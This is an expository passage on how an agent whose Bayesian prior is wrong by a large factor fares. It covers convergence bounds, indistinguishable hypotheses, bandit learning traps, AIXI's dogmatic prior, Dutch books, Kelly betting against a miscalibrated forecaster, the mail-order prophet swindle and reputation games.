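Neth's argument shows that convergence is not guaranteed, but not that real approximations will diverge. Some computable priors keep useful guarantees by assuming more about the world. The speed prior, for example, is a relative of the universal prior that also penalises programs for taking a long time to run. Leike reports that if the true process is deterministic and quick enough to compute, the number of mistakes this prior makes grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of observations. A prior can also lead to good predictions even when it gives the truth zero weight.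 The universal prior gives no weight to a coin whose bias no program can calculate, but it includes coins with biases arbitrarily close to the true one, and the fraction of tosses on which its forecasts go wrong shrinks towards zero.

The dilemma also involves a different error from the commenter's, because Putnam's sequences have zero weight, while a prior that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 still gives the truth some weight. If a computable prior gives the truth a weight of w, dominance holds and the limit of log2(1/w) bits applies, whether or not any other approximation agrees.

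### Total error and its timing

The lifetime limit caps the total excess loss, but that loss can occur at any time. Suppose an agent forecasts every day whether a dam will hold, and its probabilities are exactly right for 10,000 days. On the next day, the dam is certain to break, but the agent gives this a probability of 1/1,024. Its lifetime excess is 10 bits, all from one forecast. The agent that was wrong about the box of coins lost almost the same amount, but over many tosses. A prior can cause a sudden late loss like the dam forecaster's if it gives most of its weight to hypotheses that match the truth only until a particular date.

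Bounds on the number of bad forecasts also don't show when those forecasts will occur. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences*, give a formula that limits the expected number of forecasts that are wrong by more than a chosen amount. For an agent that gave the truth a weight of 1/1,001, the expected number of forecasts at least as bad as giving 50% to something with a 60% chance is at most about 680. The bad forecasts could come at the start or after a million good ones.

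When an agent makes repeated, independent observations and considers a simple set of hypotheses, its error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so it can estimate how accurate its predictions will be at a given point. Chernov and colleagues note that the universal prior is too general to allow a comparably useful statement about its accuracy at a particular moment. Leike describes the universal prior's convergence as both fast and slow, because it makes few mistakes in total, but when predicting a computable sequence, its confidence in the next symbol approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function.

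Log loss also doesn't measure what is at stake. Ten bits lost on whether to take an umbrella count the same as ten bits lost on the dam, and someone who knows about the error may be able to choose which forecast the agent has to bet on. Rathmanner and Hutter's bound for decisions does account for the stakes, but its unit is the largest loss that a single decision could cause. If one bad decision could lose the agent everything it has, a limit of 13.8 units gives it no protection, because losing one unit already means losing everything.

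## Errors that evidence leaves in place

An agent needs about 10 bits of evidence to correct an error factor of 1,000, but sometimes that evidence never comes, or comes too late to be useful. The rival hypotheses may predict the same observations, either forever or until some distant date. The agent may also have left the truth out of its hypotheses, or it may avoid the actions that would show it to be wrong.

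### Hypotheses that predict the same observations

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who doesn't know which of two demand models is true. In one example, the chance that a customer buys at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p under a steep model and 0.8 − 0.3p under a shallow one. At a price of 1, both models give a 50% chance. A seller who always charges 1 therefore gets a likelihood ratio of 1 from every customer, whether or not the customer buys. If the seller's odds on the steep model started at 1,000 to 1 and ought to have been even, they will still be 1,000 to 1 after a million customers.

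Doob's theorem doesn't apply, because the two models predict the same observations. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does apply, but it guarantees only that the seller's forecasts will become correct, and the forecast of 50% was correct from the start.

At a price of 1.5, the chance of a sale is 5% under the steep model and 35% under the shallow one. If the shallow model is true, about 16 customers will provide the missing 10 bits of evidence on average, so the seller could correct the error by changing the price. An agent can't do the same when it compares two universes that agree on everything it could ever see, such as a universe and a perfect simulation of the agent's experience of it.

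An error in the relative probability of two hypotheses can matter more as the agent rules out others. Suppose an agent gives a 1% probability to being in a universe called Right, 0.001% to one called Left and the rest to other universes, when it should have given Right and Left about 0.5% each. At first, each probability is off by only about half a percentage point. Observations then rule out all the other universes. The agent updates correctly, but none of the evidence favours Right over Left, so its odds are still 1,000 to 1. It is now 99.9% sure it is in Right, when it should be 50% sure.

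An error can also persist because new evidence becomes too weak to correct it. Suppose the predictions of two hypotheses become more and more alike, so that the agent gets 4 bits on average from the first day's observations, 2 from the second, 1 from the third, and so on. The average total never exceeds 8 bits. With average luck, an agent that started at 1,000 to 1 against the truth will always be at least about 2 bits short of even odds, or roughly 4 to 1 against the truth. Tiny amounts of evidence can correct a large error only if they don't shrink too quickly.

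### Hypotheses that differ only after some date

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green emerald that someone examines before that date is also grue, so these emeralds fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". The hypotheses disagree only about emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

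Goodman argued that whether green is simpler than grue depends on the words we start with. We mention a date to define grue, but someone brought up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it) would need to mention a date to define green. The same difficulty arises in choosing a programming language for the universal prior.

If there were only one such hypothesis, the agent could wait for its date and find out. But there is one for every future day. Suppose a pattern will never change, and an agent gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that it will change some day, when the right odds are even. The agent spreads its belief in a change over day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on. Each uneventful day rules out one of these hypotheses and leaves the rest untouched, so

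odds on a change after n days = 1,000 × share of the belief in a change that was on days after n

The time the agent needs depends on how quickly this share, the tail of the prior, shrinks.

| Share left after n days | Days to even odds from 1,000:1 | Days to even odds from 1,000,000:1 | Odds on a change after 10,000 days, from 1,000:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2^n | 10 | 20 | practically zero |
| 1/(n + 1) | 999 | 999,999 | about 1 to 10 |
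| 1/log2(n + 2) | about 2^1,000 | about 2^1,000,000 | about 75 to 1 |

When the share halves each day, the agent learns as fast as it did about the two-headed coin. When the share is 1/(n + 1), an error 1,000 times larger takes about 1,000 times as long to correct. With the logarithmic tail, the agent will never correct the error in practice. The universe is about 5 trillion days old, and an agent watching since the beginning would still give odds of about 24 to 1 on a change. Wyeth's case about the universal prior also includes an argument about tails.

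All the conditions of the convergence results hold here. The truth has a weight of 1/1,001, so the agent's excess loss can never exceed 9.97 bits. With the logarithmic tail, its excess loss is only 3.7 bits after 10,000 days. It then gives a change on the next day a probability of about 1 in 93,000, which is an excellent forecast, but it is still almost 99% sure that a change will come some day. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that this belief will also fade, but not how soon.

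Whether this error matters depends on what the agent has to decide. It is negligible for plans about tomorrow. But if the agent is planning a building to last 1,000 years, it puts the chance that the pattern will change in that time at 28%, while an agent with the same tail that had started from even odds would put it at 2%.

### A truth with no weight

The lifetime limit on an agent's losses assumes that its prior gives the truth some weight. If the prior gives it none, no amount of evidence will lead the agent to the truth, and its final beliefs will depend on which false hypotheses it started with.

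In *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes an agent that never settles on a hypothesis. Each observation is a number drawn from one of two bell curves, centred on +1 and −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A fresh toss of a fair coin decides which curve each number comes from. The agent believes the coin was tossed only once, at the start, so it thinks that either all the numbers come from the curve at +1 or all of them come from the curve at −1. It gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, which makes its forecast of the first number exactly right.

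After that, its forecasts get worse. Each number x multiplies the odds on +1 by e^(2x), so the odds are e^(2z) when the numbers so far add up to z. Positive and negative numbers are equally likely, so z wanders at random, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of observations. After 10,000 observations, that distance is about 141, which puts the odds above 10^120 to 1 in favour of one of the false hypotheses. But z never stops crossing zero, so the agent keeps switching between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. It spends less and less of its time in doubt. After 10,000 observations, there is only about a 2% chance that its odds are closer to even than 1,000 to 1. Meanwhile, the average of the numbers has settled near zero, which neither hypothesis predicts.

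An error of a factor of 1,000 in the agent's prior would hardly matter here, because it is equivalent to moving z by about 3.5, and z typically moves that far in six observations.

In Shalizi's next example, the agent does settle on an answer. It allows for any mean but is certain that the numbers come from a single bell curve with a variance of 1, when their true variance is 2. The agent correctly learns that the mean is 0 and becomes increasingly certain that it understands the data. About 2.3% of the numbers are more than 3 away from zero, but the agent expects 0.27%, and it keeps expecting the numbers to become less spread out. Shalizi says a sensible statistician would compare the model's predictions with the data and notice that they look nothing alike. But Bayesian updating doesn't include this check, because it only compares the agent's hypotheses with one another.

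When a set of hypotheses leaves out the truth, the posterior usually converges on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, as Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) explain in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. Shalizi's two curves were equally close to the truth, so the agent had no single closest hypothesis to converge on. Even a unique closest hypothesis can be badly wrong about what matters. A bell curve with the right mean and standard deviation can understate the chance of an outcome six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of up to about 14 million. Owhadi and his co-authors call that comparison almost perversely extreme, because a moderate amount of data would reveal the problem. They worry more about data that look like a bell curve in the middle but have somewhat fatter tails, because the difference takes far more data to detect and the catastrophic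 outcomes are in the tails.

### How close to the truth is close enough?

Owhadi and colleagues prove that an agent whose hypotheses are almost right does not always end up almost right. Their theorem covers most standard models of continuous quantities. Whatever limit is set on the size of a change to such a model and prior, some change within that limit leads to a very different estimate from the same data, provided the data are precise enough. The size of a change is the largest difference it makes to the probability of any event. The resulting estimates can range over everything that was possible under the original prior.

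In one of their examples, an agent wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1, and its hypotheses have a parameter θ that is close to 1 when the mean is close to 1. The agent observes a single value, 0.5, and estimates that the mean is 0.5. If we then make values in a very narrow range around 0.5 a billion times less probable under every hypothesis with θ below 0.999, those hypotheses barely change, because the range is so narrow. But the agent's one observation falls inside that range and counts heavily against all of them, so the agent concludes that θ is above 0.999 and the mean is close to 1.

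An obvious objection is that someone has to know the data before cutting the notch. Owhadi and colleagues reply that looking for the worst possible prior always means looking for the worst one given the data, and that rejecting their result on this ground would mean rejecting the standard way of testing how sensitive a Bayesian conclusion is. Another objection is that these hypotheses look contrived and make the actual data extremely improbable. To meet it, they require every hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. They then look at the agent's estimate of the chance that a value exceeds 0.75, which can be at most 50% before it sees the data. Afterwards, the highest possible estimate is

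1 / (1 + 1/α²)

This is 80% when α is 2 and 99% when α is 10. When α is 1, every hypothesis gives the data the same probability, so the estimate can't move, but the agent also can't learn anything. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that the ability to learn conflicts with robustness.

In odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. If the likelihood under each hypothesis can differ from a reference value by up to a factor of α in either direction, the ratio between two likelihoods can be as large as α², so odds that start at 1 to 1 can become α² to 1. Small uncertainties also compound over many observations. If the probability of each observation is uncertain by 1% in either direction, about 350 observations can produce a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

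Brittleness is therefore mainly a problem of wrong likelihoods. Multiplying the prior weight of one hypothesis by 1,000 changes its posterior odds by a factor of at most 1,000, whatever the data. The notch changes a likelihood by a factor of a billion, or 30 bits, and looks small only because Owhadi and colleagues measure distance in a way that ignores ratios. They limit their claim to the worst case, which they say is not the only measure of robustness, and they find that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

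A tiny change to the prior can also rescue an agent. Owhadi and colleagues take a prior whose hypotheses are all some distance from the truth, and move a small share of its weight to the truth and hypotheses near it. If the share is one in a million, the two priors are almost identical. An agent with the original prior will never learn the truth, but one with the new prior will have made up most of the difference after about 20 bits of evidence.

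### Acts that keep the agent from finding out

The results on convergence mostly assume that an agent's choices don't affect what it observes. But many agents see only the consequences of their own actions. Statisticians study this in the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between several arms and sees only what the chosen one pays.

Suppose arm A always pays 5, and arm B either always pays 10 or never pays anything. The right odds are even, but the agent starts at 1,000 to 1 against B being good. It values a payment in the next round at 99% of the same payment now, so an extra 5 in every round is worth 500 in total. If the agent tries B, it gains 500 if B is good, because it can keep pulling B, and loses 5 if B is bad. By the right odds, the expected gain is (500 − 5)/2, or 247.5. By the agent's odds, it is (500 − 5,000)/1,001, a loss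 of about 4.5, so the agent never tries B. It pulls A in every round and correctly forecasts a payment of 5, so its odds on B never change.

A more patient agent would try B, and one pull would correct its error completely. If the agent values a payment in the next round at 99.99% of one now, an extra 5 in every round is worth 50,000 to it, so it will try B once even if it gives odds of 1,000 to 1 against B.

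When the arms pay at random, an agent can get stuck even if its prior is right. Michael Rothschild introduced economists to this problem in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), which treats a shop's possible prices as the arms. Harrison and colleagues report that he showed that a seller who discounts the future and follows the best possible policy is not certain to learn what demand is like. After a run of bad luck at the better price, trying that price again may not be worth the expected cost. The result depends on discounting. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), F. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule without discounting leads to complete learning.

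Agents that don't count the value of learning at all do worse. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reviews research on agents that always choose the arm that looks best so far. With several arms, they typically have some chance of settling permanently on a bad one, and this chance can be substantial even if they start with many samples of each arm. The same can happen to a crowd. In an example from *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024), people choose in turn between two actions and can see how earlier choices turned out. If the first person gets a better result than the other action is expected to give, everyone else copies that choice and never tries the other action.

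The seller with the two demand models can similarly get stuck at the price of 1. If the seller gives the shallow model a probability of two-thirds and maximises revenue from the next customer, they will charge exactly 1 and never learn which model is true. This costs about 6% of revenue if the shallow model is true and 8% if the steep one is. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, call such a belief a learning trap. A belief that starts close to the trap may converge to it, because the agent's actions become less informative as the belief approaches the trap, so the belief moves less and less. They show that this can happen even when the agent gives some weight to the future, if that weight is small enough.

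### The dogmatic prior

An agent may also avoid a test because it expects a bad result. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, describes an extreme case. It concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI uses a universal prior over all computable environments and chooses the acts with the highest expected discounted reward. The value of a policy is the discounted average of its expected rewards. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the value does too.

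Leike and Hutter start with any universal prior and any policy that a computer can carry out, however foolish. They add an environment, which they call "hell", that behaves exactly as the original prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. For any small number ε, they give hell a weight of 1/2 and the original prior a weight of ε/2. The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment has some weight. They prove that an agent with this prior will keep following the policy as long as it has followed it so far and the policy's value under the original prior is more than ε.

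With ε = 1/1,000, the odds on hell are 1,000 to 1. Deviating has an expected value of at most 1/1,001, because the agent gets nothing if hell exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The policy is worth more than 1/1,000, so the agent follows it. If the policy is worth 0.002 and the best alternative is worth 1, an error factor of 1,000 is enough to make the agent give up 99.8% of the reward it could have had.

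The agent's belief in hell never changes, because both hypotheses predict the same observations for as long as it obeys. The likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the seller who always charged 1, but here it stays at 1 because the agent's fear of hell keeps it from disobeying. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that under suitable conditions the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value. But the agent doesn't learn the value of the policies it never tries.

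Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If its dogma is a policy that gets only every third digit right, it will earn 1/3 per digit on average, less than by guessing at random. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep an agent on any arm that gives some reward.

By one measure, such a prior takes little to build. The programming language that produces it can run programs written in an ordinary language with at most 10 extra bits when ε is 1/1,000. Running its programs in an ordinary language requires extra bits that describe the whole policy. A rule against languages that are complicated to define would therefore exclude dogmas that take a long program to state, but not simple ones such as "do nothing".

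An agent that cares only about its next reward is an exception. It will predict digits well despite a dogmatic prior, because no later punishment can deter it. Leike and Hutter also cite a positive result for environments in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes. Such environments contain no permanent hell, and looking further ahead gives the agent more to gain from learning how they work.

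### What forced exploration repairs, and what it risks

The simplest remedy is to make the agent try acts that look bad under its prior. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller with two possible models of demand learns exponentially fast which one is true if it avoids prices at which the models nearly agree. With two modified versions of the seller's policy, the total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive, where loss is measured against a seller who knew the true model from the start.

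*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling for AIXI, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts as if it were true. An agent with odds of 1,000 to 1 on hell will pick a different hypothesis about once in every 1,001 draws. If that leads it to deviate and it then receives any reward, it rules out hell for good. This takes time proportional to the error factor, so a factor of a million would take about a million draws.

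Leike and Hutter discuss another remedy, an agent called BayesExp that adds bursts of exploration. Its average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero whichever universal prior it uses. But it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because once an agent has fallen into a trap it can't escape, the best possible value from there may be close to zero, and an agent that gets close to zero then meets the standard.

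The danger remains even if the agent's odds are right. Suppose obeying is worth 0.6, and deviating is worth 0.9 if there is no hell and 0 if there is one. If the correct odds are even, deviating has an expected value of 0.45, so an agent with the right prior would obey. Forcing that agent to explore would lower its expected value by 0.15. The dogmatic agent also obeys, which is the right choice here even though its odds are wrong by a factor of 1,000.

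Exploration also can't supply a missing hypothesis. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, study agents whose prior excludes the truth and whose acts affect what they see. Such an agent can settle only on an act that looks best under the hypotheses that best fit the data that act produces. There may be several such acts, and the agent's initial beliefs can make it very likely to settle on a particular one. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) find that an agent using Thompson sampling to choose between two wrong models may never settle on a belief or a policy, however much data it collects.

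A limited period of exploration also fails to remove hypotheses that differ from the truth only after it ends. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* argues that an agent with a good prior will explore as much as it should without being forced. With a bad prior, forced exploration may not help enough, because the agent can fail to rule out some environments during the learning period that cause a disaster afterwards. For example, an agent that spends its first 1,000 days disobeying in every way it can think of will find no evidence against a hell that punishes disobedience only from day 10,000.

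## What someone who knows the error can win

An agent with a wrong prior can lose more when somebody else knows about the error, because that person can choose which bets to offer and when. By the Dutch book theorem, a well-known result in philosophy, consistent probabilities protect an agent from one kind of exploitation, but not from the kind that a wrong prior makes possible.

### Sure losses and expected losses

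A Dutch book is a set of bets that costs the agent money however they turn out. Suppose an agent gives each of two horses in a race a 30% chance of winning, but only a 50% chance that one of them will win. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on each horse for $30 each, and each ticket pays $100 if its horse wins. The bookmaker also buys a ticket from the agent for $50 that pays $100 if either horse wins. If one of them wins, the agent collects $100 and owes $100, and if neither does, no more money changes hands. The agent has paid $60 and received $50, so it loses $10 in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that each bet in such a set is fair by the agent's own odds, and only the combination guarantees a loss.

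*Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt, 1993) describes the standard scenario, in which an agent announces its odds and commits to taking bets of any size. A cunning bettor knows these odds but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. The agent has put two prices on the same thing, so the bettor can sell it to the agent at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one. Armendt thinks the agent's loss matters mainly as a dramatic illustration of this inconsistency.

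A converse theorem shows that an agent whose probabilities obey the laws of probability can't suffer a Dutch book. If each bet the agent accepts has an expected value of at least zero by its own probabilities, then so does any finite set of those bets, so the set can't lose money in every case.

The agent that sold a $10 ticket on the two-headed coin for two cents is consistent in this sense, and it keeps the two cents if the coin is fair. But someone who knows what is in the box will make about $5 on average from each ticket, and someone who has seen both sides of the coin can buy only when it is two-headed, for a certain profit of $9.98. The theorem doesn't protect the agent from either buyer, because both know something the agent doesn't.

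### How much an informed bettor can multiply a stake

The agent's losses to an informed bettor still have a limit, at least in proportion to what the bettor risks. Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and can't borrow. Before each coin toss, the agent sells tickets that pay $1 on heads or $1 on tails, at prices equal to its probabilities. The bettor knows the true probabilities and divides all its money between the two tickets in proportion to those probabilities. If heads has a true chance of 60% and the agent puts it at 50%, heads multiplies the bettor's money by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

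These are the same likelihood ratios that Bayes' rule uses. Shafer (2021) shows in *Testing by betting* that the factor by which someone multiplies their money when betting against a forecast is always a likelihood ratio, and he recommends that scientists report evidence in this form. In one example, someone who doubts a weather forecaster starts with $1 and bets against the forecasts every day, never risking more than they have. If they have $1,000 after a year or two, that is convincing evidence against the forecaster. Splitting the money across outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities follows a rule that John Kelly published in 1956, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets.

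Over a whole series of observations x, the opponent multiplies its stake by

μ(x) / M(x) ≤ 1/w

where μ is the truth, M is the agent's forecast and w is the weight that the agent's prior gave to the truth. The logarithm of this ratio is the agent's excess log loss, so the opponent's money doubles for every bit the agent loses.

When w is 1/1,001, the opponent can never turn $1 into more than $1,001. If the coin has two heads and the opponent knows it, the opponent bets everything on heads each time and has about $506 after ten tosses and $1,000 after twenty. By then the agent charges almost a dollar for a ticket on heads, so the opponent can win very little more. An agent that never learned and kept selling these tickets for 50 cents would have turned the opponent's dollar into more than a million over the same twenty tosses.

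Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, explain the limit in another way. They prove that when every trader in a market follows Kelly's rule, the price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Each outcome moves money between traders exactly as Bayes' rule would move probability between hypotheses. A trader who starts with 1/1,001 of the money can at most win all of it, multiplying their wealth by 1,001. In a simulation with 100 traders whose beliefs never changed, the market price still closely followed the observed frequency of the event, because the more accurate traders gained a growing share of the money.

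### Knowing about the error without knowing the truth

The opponent may know that the agent is wrong about the box but not know which coin came out of it. It can then spend half of its dollar on tickets that pay if the coin has two heads and half on tickets that pay if it is fair, at the agent's odds. It ends up with $500.50 if the coin has two heads and about 50 cents if it is fair, or about $250 on average. On average, this opponent can multiply its money by at most the largest factor by which the agent's prior underrates any hypothesis, which is ½ divided by 1/1,001, or 500.5. With two hypotheses, this is always less than the error factor k.

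An opponent who only suspects that a forecaster is wrong, without knowing how, can still profit. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) studies bettors who split their initial money among many strategies and leave each share in its own strategy. Suppose a forecaster always gives heads a 50% chance, and 600 out of 1,000 tosses land heads. A bettor who knew from the start that the coin had a 0.6 chance of heads would have turned $1 into about $555 million. One who spread the dollar evenly over every possible bias would have about $22 million. Not knowing the bias is a small handicap against a forecaster who never learns, because with an even split, the gap between the logarithms of the two fortunes grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tosses, even in the worst case.

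An agent that does learn can survive in a market for a long time. Suppose it trades with an informed bettor, each starts with $500, and both follow Kelly's rule. The bettor can never have more than 1,001 times as much money as the agent, so the agent always keeps at least about $1 of the $1,000. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove more generally that, other things being equal, markets in which people can trade on every possible event favour Bayesians whose priors include the truth. They also show that the number of unknown quantities these Bayesians have to learn affects which of them survive. Both conclusions can fail if some of those trades are unavailable.

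An agent can lose as much by having more to learn as by having a wrong prior. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives the standard rate for a Bayesian that has to learn d unknown numbers: in log wealth, it falls behind by d/2 times the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a single coin of unknown bias, the informed bettor's lead therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of tosses. After a million tosses, the informed bettor is ahead by a factor of several hundred, even if the agent's prior was reasonable.

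### When the stakes have no limit

The limit of 1,001 is on how many times over an opponent can multiply their money, so an opponent who starts with more can win more. Suppose an agent that maximises expected money gives an event a probability of 1/1,001. For $1,000, it will sell a ticket that pays $1,001,000 if the event happens, because $1,000 is exactly the ticket's expected cost by the agent's own odds. If the true chance is ½, the expected cost is $500,500, so the agent's expected loss on the sale is $499,500. An agent with $1 million in the bank would lose all of it if the event happened, while the opponent would have risked only $1,000.

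Evidence arrives too late to help with a bet like this. The sale wouldn't look reckless to the agent beforehand, because it thinks it has a 99.9% chance of keeping the $1,000.

Kelly's rule makes an agent bet more carefully, but it doesn't make up for the wrong odds. The agent won't sell at a price equal to its own probability, but if the opponent offers twice that price, it will risk half its wealth. An agent with $1 million would risk $500,000 to gain about $1,000, on an event that is as likely as not to happen.

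A sensible agent might wonder why anyone was so keen to buy. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that, in theory, rational traders shouldn't bet against each other at all, since the market price already contains at least as much information as any one of them has, but that in practice people do agree to disagree, and trade. The agent can learn from an offer only if its hypotheses include the possibility that the buyer knows better. If it gives this possibility 1,000 times too little weight, it has the same problem as before.

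An ordinary gambler also needs the bet to pay out. If an agent has the wrong odds between two universes that look exactly alike, someone who knows this can't collect on a bet against the agent, because nobody will ever observe which universe they are in. Simulators could avoid this problem by trading for acts that the agent performs immediately.

### Evidence made to order

An opponent can also arrange what the agent sees instead of betting against its beliefs. In an old swindle called the mail-order prophet, the swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that the price of a certain share will rise over the next month and the other half that it will fall. A month later, the swindler writes again to the 512 people who received the correct forecast, and again predicts a rise to half and a fall to the rest. After ten rounds and 2,046 letters, one reader has received ten correct forecasts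 in a row. The swindler then offers to sell this reader an eleventh forecast.

The ten correct forecasts are evidence for the reader who personally received them, even though the scheme is certain to produce such a reader. In a scam, each of the 1,024 readers had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of receiving ten correct forecasts, whereas a real prophet would have been right every time. The likelihood ratio of prophet to scam is therefore 1,024, and the reader is right to update by that much.

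A correct prior protects the reader. If the correct odds that the sender is a real prophet are 1 to 1,000,000, ten correct predictions raise them only to about 1 to 977. A reader whose odds are 1,000 times too high starts at 1 to 1,000 and ends at slightly better than even. Suppose both readers plan to bet $1,000 at even money on whatever the next letter predicts, and care only about expected money. The reader with the correct odds would pay up to about $1 for the letter, and the other would pay up to about $506.

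| Reader's prior odds on a prophet | Rounds needed to reach even odds | First letters | Cost of all the letters at 50 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 10 | 1,024 | about $1,000 |
| 1 to 1 million | 20 | about 1 million | about $1 million |
| 1 to 1 billion | 30 | about 1.1 billion | about $1.1 billion |
| 1 to 1 trillion | 40 | about 1.1 trillion | more letters than there are people |

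An error factor of 1,000 saves the swindler ten rounds and cuts the number of letters about a thousandfold, which can make a prohibitively expensive fraud cheap.

A mathematical result called Ville's inequality limits what the swindler can do to any one reader. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) explains it in terms of gambling. If the odds are fair, a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying their money by 1,000. A reader who bet $1 on the first forecast at even money and kept betting all the winnings would have $1,024 after ten correct forecasts. If the forecasts are worthless, a reader has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting that far. The swindler can't improve those odds by choosing when to stop, because the limit covers every stopping point. But the limit applies to each reader separately, so the swindler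 can get around it by writing to a thousand people.

A swindler who can hide failed forecasts doesn't need many readers. Suppose one secretly writes 1,024 sets of ten yes-or-no forecasts, covering every possible combination of outcomes. The swindler discards each set that goes wrong and publishes the remaining one in a newspaper. Its readers were certain to see ten correct forecasts whether the forecaster was a prophet or a fraud, so the correct likelihood ratio is now 1. Readers who use 1,024 instead misunderstand how the evidence was selected, and even a perfect prior won't protect them if the swindler starts with enough sets.

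It also helps to allow for tricks that one can't yet explain. Suppose a reader gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that some unknown trick, such as a false postmark, can make every forecast look correct, and odds of 1 to 1,000,000 that the writer is a prophet. Correct forecasts support both explanations equally, so however many arrive, the reader will still think a trick 1,000 times more likely than a prophet. If the reader's prior favours prophets by a further factor of 1,000, the two explanations start out equally likely, and no number of letters will change that or correct the error.

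### Trust that an enemy earns

A patient opponent can build trust by being useful. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and this can support long-term cooperation without a binding contract. But sometimes they benefit from exploiting that trust. An enemy may therefore tell the truth about small matters for years and save the lie for a high-stakes decision.

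Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, but an agent gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that the adviser is a friend. The agent faces a decision in which good advice would earn it $100 and a lie would cost it $90,000. At the agent's odds, following the advice has an expected value of about $10. At the true, even odds, it has an expected loss of $44,950. The largest loss an agent will risk for each dollar of possible gain is proportional to its odds that the adviser is a friend. If those odds are 1,000 times too high, an enemy can wait for a betrayal that does 1,000 times as much damage.

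If friends and enemies both tell the truth about small matters, each true report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the adviser's good record does not correct the error. Only the lie itself would reveal an enemy, and it costs the agent $90,000. An agent that starts with a good prior can also end up with this error. If it wrongly assumes that an enemy would lie about half of the small matters, each true report doubles its odds that the adviser is a friend, and ten of them produce an error factor of 1,024. The enemy then creates the error just by making ten true reports, which may also have helped the agent.

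In other cases, someone who knows the error profits by keeping up the pretence. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, study a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents. The opponents give some probability to the player being a type that acts in one particular way whatever happens. A player of another type can imitate this behaviour, and the opponents will eventually expect it.

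In a hypothetical game, a landowner decides each morning whether to post guards at a bridge. A different merchant arrives each day and must choose, before seeing the bridge, whether to pay a $10 toll or try to cross without paying. If there are guards, a merchant who hasn't paid loses goods worth $20. Guards cost the landowner $5 a day, and everyone hears afterwards whether they were there. A merchant will pay if the chance of guards is above one half. If the game were played only once and everyone knew that the landowner cared only about money, there would be no guards and nobody would pay.

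Now suppose the merchants give some probability, p, to the landowner being a fanatic who posts guards every day regardless. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a short proof that their doubts can't last. Whenever guards appear on a day when the merchants gave them at most a 50% chance, the probability of a fanatic at least doubles. It can't rise above 1, so, as with the limit on an agent's wrong guesses,

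number of days of doubt ≤ ln(1/p) / ln 2

If p is 1 in a million, this allows at most 19 days of doubt. If the merchants' prior is 1,000 times too high, so that p is 1 in 1,000, it allows at most 9 days. After that, a landowner who keeps posting guards makes a profit of $5 a day. Each merchant does well to pay because they correctly expect guards, even though they are wrong about the landowner's motives.

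How much the error is worth depends on the landowner's patience. A landowner who values a dollar tomorrow at 99 cents today is guaranteed an average of at least $3.26 a day against merchants with the correct prior, and at least $4.14 against merchants whose prior is wrong by a factor of 1,000. For a landowner who values tomorrow's dollar at 99.99 cents, the guarantees are $4.98 and $4.99. A very patient landowner gains almost nothing from the error, because even the tiny probability of fanaticism in the correct prior is enough to build a reputation on.

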